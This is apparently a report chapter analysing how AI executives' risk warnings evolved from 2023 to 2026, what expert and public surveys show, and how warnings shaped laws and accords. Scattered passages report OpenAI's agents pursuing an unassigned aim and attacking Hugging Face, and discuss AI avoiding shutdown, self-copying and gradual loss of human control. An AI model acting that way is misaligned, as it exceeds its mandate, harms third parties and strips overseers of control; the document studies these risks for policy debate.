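Andreessen, a venture capitalist, replied to the warnings in June 2023 with the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, with no goals of its own, so the idea that it might decide to kill people is a category error. He said believers in the danger had no testable hypothesis and couldn't explain how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He also compared the campaign for AI rules to US Prohibition, which had support from sincere reformers ("Baptists") and from criminals who profited from the ban ("bootleggers"). In his view, executives who wanted licences that would keep out competitors were the bootleggers.

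The first argument has held up poorly, because OpenAI's agents did not need human-like desires to pursue an aim nobody had given them. The second was a fair demand in 2023, and labs and evaluators have since partly met it with thresholds and tests. The third also applies to Andreessen, because his firm invests in AI start-ups that licensing would have burdened. In October 2023 he went further and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed, "a form of murder". Ng, who had not changed his mind since 2015, said the same month that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

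### Altman before the Senate

At the hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman told senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed safety standards, independent audits, and an agency that would license models above some level of capability and could revoke those licences. But eight days later he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

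Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about winning the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe and require a heavy-handed prior approval process. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a light federal framework instead of fifty sets of state rules, and thought the industry should work out standards before the government adopted any.

Altman was answering a leading question from Cruz, and he may have meant only that a badly designed approval process would be disastrous. But a licensing agency is a form of prior approval, and he did not use the hearing to argue for a well-designed one. The main reason he gave was competition with China, where DeepSeek had released a strong and cheap model that January. OpenAI was also raising tens of billions of dollars, and the new administration disliked AI regulation. Nobody had found since 2023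 that powerful models were safer than Altman had feared then. His new position therefore makes sense only if falling behind China is a grave danger, or if the 2023 proposal was a mistake.

### Amodei's three positions in 2026

Amodei changed his position faster than any other executive and explained himself at greater length. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and wrote that a national security official might call it the most serious threat in a century. He thought such AI could be only one or two years away. Yet the only AI safety rules he wanted immediately were transparency laws, with stronger rules to follow if the evidence supported them. He argued that rules can destroy economic value, that they bind people who doubt the danger and might be right, and that useless requirements provoke a backlash against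 all safety law.

He also called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company stopped, he argued, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He thought only a "slight moderation" was possible. Democracies could deny those states advanced chips, then use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

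Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this step-by-step approach "dangerously naive" because governments might need most of Amodei's own timeline of one or two years just to respond. The criticism was fair, and by June Amodei had accepted part of it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worried that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

Amodei said he changed his mind between January and June mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved dangerously good at cyberattacks. He now wanted outside experts to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. His proposal followed the example of the Federal Aviation Administration. He thus accepted the comparison with cars and aircraft "at least at the current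 stage", but thought later systems might be more like nuclear materials. He thought the evidence in June did not yet justify going further.

By September he wanted to slow AI development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

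1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, permanently.
2. Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Neither of Amodei's reasons resolves his objection from January that others would carry on. A greater danger makes an agreement more valuable but no easier to enforce. He did admit that the third step would be hard to verify, and pacing could perhaps count as a larger version of the moderation he had allowed for in January. Even so, readers of the January essay would not have expected his position in September.

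Supporters of conditional commitments should like the pattern of these changes. In January Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", and he changed his position twice when he thought such evidence had arrived. But he had not said in advance what evidence would count, so nobody else could have held him to that condition.

At the end of November, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay set out principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. This is the most important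 gap in Amodei's case, because if good choices can't make the risks very small, his reasons for slowing down are also reasons for stopping.

### The split of September 2026

Employees had made a similar request before their bosses did. In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted a slowdown to be possible, but did not say that it should happen yet.

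In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and used social media to accuse the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay on 12 September. According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, and it had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons.

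The executives who supported pacing disagreed about who should be in charge of it. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected their statements:

- **Altman** said that progress would stay rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that the benefit was worth the cost. His company wanted national safety requirements and global standards. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, adds that he had called for a compact between Washington and Beijing.
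- **Musk** had suggested that summer that rival labs should review each other's new models for a week or two. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready for release.
- **Hassabis**, chairman of Google DeepMind, thought the details of Amodei's plan needed work "but the direction is correct". He had proposed a standards body, probably paid for by the industry, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.
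- **Satya Nadella**, head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and outside evaluators, but did not want a handful of companies to control the process. He wanted academics and many countries to take part.

These four plans differ considerably. One advantage of Musk's plan is that competitors understand the technology and have a motive to find faults. But they also have a motive to exaggerate them to delay a rival, so someone neutral would still have to settle disputes. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. The others gave no figure in the statements Huamani collected, and a company could claim to support pacing while slowing down very little.

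Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown on 15 September. Besides what customers want, he pointed to the "significant liability" that companies face if their AI does harm. He thought every lab had the responsibility and the ability to move at a safe pace by itself. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, saying "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Huang thinks companies should pause if their products are unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

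Everyone in the dispute accepted that a lab should sometimes hold a model back. They disagreed about whether it would do so while its rivals kept going. Amodei answered the point about liability in November, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He wants both regulation and liability, and does not think liability alone can ensure safety. On the same day as Zuckerberg's post, he had also argued that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could provide. If he is right, users would lose less from slower progress than it seems, at least for a few years, though patients whose cure depends on a more capable model would still have to wait longer for it.

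### Handing decisions to AI

In November the debate shifted to whether people should stay in control even if nothing goes wrong. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

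Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei told the New York Times that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

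Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks.

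None of those remarks amounts to surrendering free will, and most of them fit the distinction. The exception is the imagined economy, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The distinction is also less clear than Amodei made it sound. Governments assess taxes, approve benefits and inspect factories, and AI might one day do each of these tasks better than officials. People could reverse any one of these handovers, but if they made all of them, they might have given up government without ever deciding to. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of gradual loss of control.

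Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with this criticism. The criticism has some merit, because OpenAI and Meta also sell agents that act with little supervision. Defending human control is also popular and requires almost no sacrifice from an executive. Musk, who was no more reassuring than Amodei, expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors".

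### What the speakers had to gain

Each position in the September dispute suited the speaker's company in some ways and hurt it in others.

| Speaker | How the position suits the company | How it hurts the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Rivals would have to adopt practices it already has | Delays its own models and alarms some investors |
| Altman, OpenAI | Helps restore trust after the break-in; slows a rival that has overtaken it | Costs money and delays products |
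| Musk, xAI | Gives a lab behind the leaders time to catch up | The same limits would apply to xAI |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Google can pay for testing more easily than small rivals can | Slower improvement in Google's products |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Gives Microsoft a say over labs whose models it sells | Slower improvement in those models |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Avoids new rules and outside inspectors | Gives up a chance to catch the leaders |
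| Huang, Nvidia | More training means more chip sales | A disaster could turn the public against AI |

Each of these leaders has interests on both sides of the dispute, so interests explain less about their positions than they seem to. Musk and Zuckerberg both run labs that are behind and might benefit if the leading labs slowed down, yet the two men took opposite sides. It would have been hard to predict these leaders' positions from their companies' finances alone, except perhaps Huang's.

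Karpf makes the most detailed argument about motives. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Karpf thinks all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators with desks inside the labs. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there. He expects an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic staff, doing similar work for perhaps a fifth of the salary, to eventually apply for a job there. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its fraud came to light.

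The worry about evaluators is sound, but the evidence on it so far is mixed. METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's risk reports, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, but Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could see. Karpf's broader charge, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, is overstated, because Amodei has taken positions that a company seeking only convenient rules would not take. In June he asked for the government to have the power to block models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November Amodei also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one. Amodei opposed any rule that would protect a company from liability just because it had complied with AI law.

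The share sale is also weak evidence of motive. Someone who cared mainly about money would have gone ahead with it, and so would someone who believed a careful company has to stay in the lead to influence the others.

### What a motive proves

A financial motive makes a statement less informative but does not make it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI poses a serious danger. An executive who profits from warnings might give one 90% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it is not. The warning should raise the reader's estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. It is very weak evidence of danger, but it gives no reason to think that AI is safe. Similarly, reassurance from someone who sells chips may be very weak evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous.

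A warning is more likely to be sincere if giving it harms the speaker's own interests. An executive in that position might speak up in 40% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it is not, so a warning would raise the estimated probability of danger from 50% to 80%. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning. Anthropic also made some sacrifices before Amodei's essay appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

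But sincere people can be wrong. Suppose that insiders believe there is a serious danger in 60% of cases where it exists and in 40% where it doesn't. If the danger was thought 50% likely to exist, proof that an insider sincerely believes in it would raise that estimate only to 60%. James Watson supported the pause on recombinant DNA against his own interest as a scientist, and later dismissed the fears behind it. By contrast, Robert Kehoe's industry funding was a good reason to check his reassurances about leaded petrol, but it took measurements to show that he was wrong.

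Agreement between executives is weaker evidence than their number suggests when they rely on the same information. In September they were all reacting to the same attack, they read each other's posts, and some of them had worked together.

Executives can stay consistent by ignoring evidence, so consistency alone doesn't make them more trustworthy. Huang and Zuckerberg have stayed closest to their old positions, though Zuckerberg changed on a related question in 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Musk's estimate of the danger has hardly changed since 2014, and he backed California's SB 1047 in 2024. But he wanted government regulators in 2017 and now proposes reviews by competitors. Altman has moved from supporting licensing to opposing prior approval, and then to supporting pacing. Each time, his new position was close to what his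 audience wanted to hear, which is a reason to give it less weight, though the attack by OpenAI's own agents would have been a good reason for the last change.

Executives are much more reliable on what happens inside their companies than on whether humanity will survive. Nobody has a record of successfully forecasting extinction. But Amodei could see how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and two months after his essay, METR measured the improvement and found that the pace had roughly doubled.

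## What surveys show about experts and the public

Technology executives are a small group, and each has a company's interests to consider. Surveys include many more people, among them researchers who study or build AI but don't run a lab.

### Researchers and forecasters

The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. On one version of the question, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

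The researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2047, compared with 2061 in a survey published in 2018. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether real progress changed their minds or they were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2018 figure was more than 40 years away, which doesn't fit that habit, so progress probably had some effect.

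The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The institute regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

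| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress here means AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimated risk is four-fifths lower with slow progress, but a slow-progress world might also differ in other ways, so slowing AI wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by that much. Still, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt.

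Some panellists doubted that a catastrophe would grow so large because they expected warning events to bring protective rules first. The panel's other forecasts partly fit this view. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. That is about 12 times the forecast chance of a global catastrophe by then under rapid progress. But these forecasts don't show that the smaller disaster would come first, or that governments would respond well. Experts gave only even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

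The panel expects AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. These are forecasts of panellists' opinions, but they are easy to misread as forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Readers criticised how the institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented a question of this kind, and the institute revised it.

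The experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same spring 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked about AGI, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. By 8 May, METR had measured 3.1 hours. That left more than seven months for AI to pass the forecast, but a single measurement is weak evidence that the panel generally underestimates progress.

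### The off switch

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about correction. Of 111 AI experts, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Most (77%) thought technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. Believing that the risks are overstated is compatible with believing that researchers should be concerned about them, and at least a fifth of the experts must have believed both.

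Field also asked how well the experts knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Experts who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

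The difference was larger for the off switch. Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 26 people, so 15% is about four. Field's sample included about ten safety researchers, nearly all of whom strongly rejected the statement. If all ten were in the first group and none agreed, the figure for the other 16 people would be 25%, and the gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to 16.

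Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they don't know the safety research, rather than because they disagree with it. This is plausible, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Field tested the idea by giving each expert one of four short texts, three of them warnings and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is some evidence against Field's explanation, although five minutes of reading gives an expert little familiarity with the research.

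Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% replied, which could bias the results badly. Suppose 30% of the people emailed were very worried about AI, and 20% of them replied but only 6% of the others did. Field would have received about 111 replies, which matches the actual number, but 59% of them would have come from very worried people. The bias could equally run the other way if worried people were less likely to reply.

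The split is probably real, at least in broad terms. Experts who trusted the off switch also tended to see AI as a tool without goals and to want AGI soon. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 for *Method, Mind, and Morality* and identified similar debates over whether AI is a tool or a kind of mind and whether to speed it up or slow it down.

### Eight weeks of argument

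In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether much longer discussion would bring people sceptical of existential risk from AI and people concerned about it closer to agreement. It recruited 11 of each, who read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that this changed little. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4. Those three had apparently become more hopeful about society's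 response.

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. They also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap of nearly 23 percentage points by only about 1.2.

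Both sides thought AI would very probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. They still disagreed about four things:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

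The last of these is close to the dispute about later correction, and much of the rest was about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar estimates of the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics mostly expected people to have centuries to notice and correct mistakes.

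The study was small and its participants were unusual. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were specialists, so differences in opinion are hard to separate from differences in profession. The concerned group also came through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and from the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. The sceptics said they gave more weight to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory, so it would be worth asking them again after the attack on Hugging Face.

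### What Americans want

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll from the same month in which Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

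AP-NORC interviewed people about two weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing, but executives can't have created most of this concern that September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% of Americans already wanted strict regulation in August, while 25% wanted minimal regulation. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

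People may want slower AI progress for reasons other than fear of irreversible harm, such as worry about jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Retraining or unemployment pay could satisfy someone who mainly fears losing their job, but neither would help prevent a loss of control over AI.

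The public was less optimistic about AI than LEAP's experts but thought the major harm event less likely, which supports this reading. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The public gave the major harm event a 35% chance, while experts gave it 62%.

Americans also doubt AI companies' motives. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May (margin of error 2.7 points) and found that 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. The same share thought they were trying to replace human workers, but 71% thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% said businesses were not open enough about how they use AI.

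Distrust of companies doesn't always come with trust in government. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how President Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In a Fox News poll, men and older voters preferred Congress to take control of AI development, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor its own products.

These polls didn't include the possible downsides of slowing down. Support might fall if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug or China taking the lead, and rise if it mentioned an attack by AI agents. AP-NORC did ask about competing priorities, and slightly fewer than half of adults rated competition with China as highly important.

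### Whether warnings change minds

Critics of existential-risk warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

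The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, they also seemed to make people rate present harms as less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment didn't replicate it. The difference there was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. People remained more worried about present harms than about existential risks throughout.

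This is good evidence against the idea that a few headlines distract individual readers. But the participants came from an online research panel, and the experiments did not test the effects of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also don't show whether warnings redirect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Unlike a survey participant, a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risks to address.

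A longer event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect, though the evidence is weaker. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk on the case for AI doom. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after, estimating the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

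The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, a move of just one range among the seven people could choose from. The mean rose by about six points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

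This audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its starting median was ten times that of the researchers in 2023. The study had no control group, and people who had just heard Soares may have felt pressure to agree. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left unconvinced. Soares also co-authored the study, and he and Kestin acknowledge most of these weaknesses. The results still suggest newcomers can change their minds in an hour, but nobody checked whether the change lasted.

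None of these studies shows whether it matters who gives the warning. Field's texts had different authors, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the technologist Bill Joy, and experts rated Russell's most favourably. But the texts also made different arguments, so the authors' reputations may not have affected the ratings. A proper test would give all readers the same warning, but tell some that it came from an AI company executive and others that it came from an independent scientist. No such experiment has come to light. People who think AI companies want power might dismiss the executive's warning, or they might find it more alarming because it seems to hurt the company's interests.

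### Belief and risk

Surveys measure what people believe about AI, not how dangerous it is. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the median belief, but it can't remove an error that most respondents share. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In earlier research by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and about one in 15 million with another, which suggests that many people have no settled number in mind.

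A single percentage also hides what a person doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and nobody can narrow that range without looking at the uncertain sides. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance is the main uncertainty in AI risk. Asking more people to guess would not reduce it much, but testing AI systems might.

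Time alone won't settle the disagreement either. Suppose someone in 2023 thought the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% equally likely to be the right estimate. If humanity reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe, that person should be only 56% confident in the sceptics' figure, because even with a 20% risk, humanity would avoid one four times out of five. The institute can score its participants' forecasts for 2030 much sooner, but someone who predicts AI's abilities well may still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe.

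People may be able to agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability of disaster. One of the sceptics thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". In the earlier example of deploying an AI system or waiting to learn whether it is safe, someone who put the possible loss at a million would wait at either a 0.12% or a 20% chance of an uncorrected disaster. But that example assumes that waiting reveals whether the system is safe, and people who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether waiting would do so.

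## How the statements affected law and company policy

Politicians acted on AI several times between 2023 and 2026, often soon after an executive had warned about it. The timing is weak evidence that the warnings caused the action, because the same events, such as the success of ChatGPT and the attack on Hugging Face, worried both executives and politicians. Comparing what the executives asked for with the laws and agreements that followed gives better evidence.

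### From a licensing agency to voluntary promises

The White House was already talking to the labs when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models for serious dangers before release, let outsiders take part in the testing and protect their models from theft. They did not agree to licensing. Altman's testimony probably did little to bring about these promises.

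His request led to a proposal from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who headed the subcommittee that had heard him. In September 2023, they published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license advanced models, but Congress never passed it.

The July promises carried no penalties. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping such promises. The companies averaged a little over half of the possible points, and 11 received no points for disclosures about protecting their models' trained parameters.

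President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that federal agencies completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred actions due in the order's first year. Executives' warnings were at most one influence on the order. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

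The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025. The election explains this reversal much better than anything people had learned about AI's risks.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 is more clearly linked to the warnings. The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Its political arm co-sponsored the bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. The table compares the bill's final text with SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted a year later.

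| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Publish it and follow it |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
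| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| For | Anthropic (cautiously, after changes), Musk | Anthropic |
| Against or unconvinced | OpenAI, Google, Meta | OpenAI sought changes; Meta called the law a positive step once it had passed |

Anthropic, the lab whose leaders express the most public concern about AI risks, visibly influenced SB 1047. In July 2024, it asked legislators to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing safety standards in advance. In August, legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue a company over poor precautions before any harm or imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The change Anthropic had requested moved the bill away from precaution and towards later correction.

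OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. This was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, but Congress was not close to passing any such law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models and could miss small ones that were just as dangerous. Political pressure may also have influenced his decision, since many of the affected companies are based in California and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill.

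Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law makes companies publish their plans and report incidents. This suits people who want more evidence before they regulate, and it gives people who want stronger rules some of the evidence they need. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards.

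### Two executive orders in 2026

In May 2026 the Trump administration prepared an executive order on reviewing new AI models. The White House dropped it hours before the planned signing, after technology leaders objected. The timing suggests that their objections mattered, but Trump already disliked AI regulation and wanted to stay ahead of China, so he may have needed little persuasion.

Trump signed a different order on 2 June. According to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, the order prioritises cyber defence that uses AI, sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and provides for classified benchmarks for AI models. This emphasis on cybersecurity more closely matches the abilities Claude Mythos Preview had recently shown than any executive's general warning about AI.

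By September, the administration had a framework for reviewing frontier models but had not released it publicly. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, since a published list of what a model can attack would help attackers. But keeping the framework itself secret makes it hard for outsiders to know what would happen to a model that did badly.

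The White House also proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). It had not become law by July. If enacted, it could remove state requirements such as those in SB 53 without adding comparable federal ones.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out, "super intelligence" here means AI in general, which is how Trump prefers to use the term. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety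 Accord*). Microsoft, whose chief executive had wanted wider participation in pacing, did not sign.

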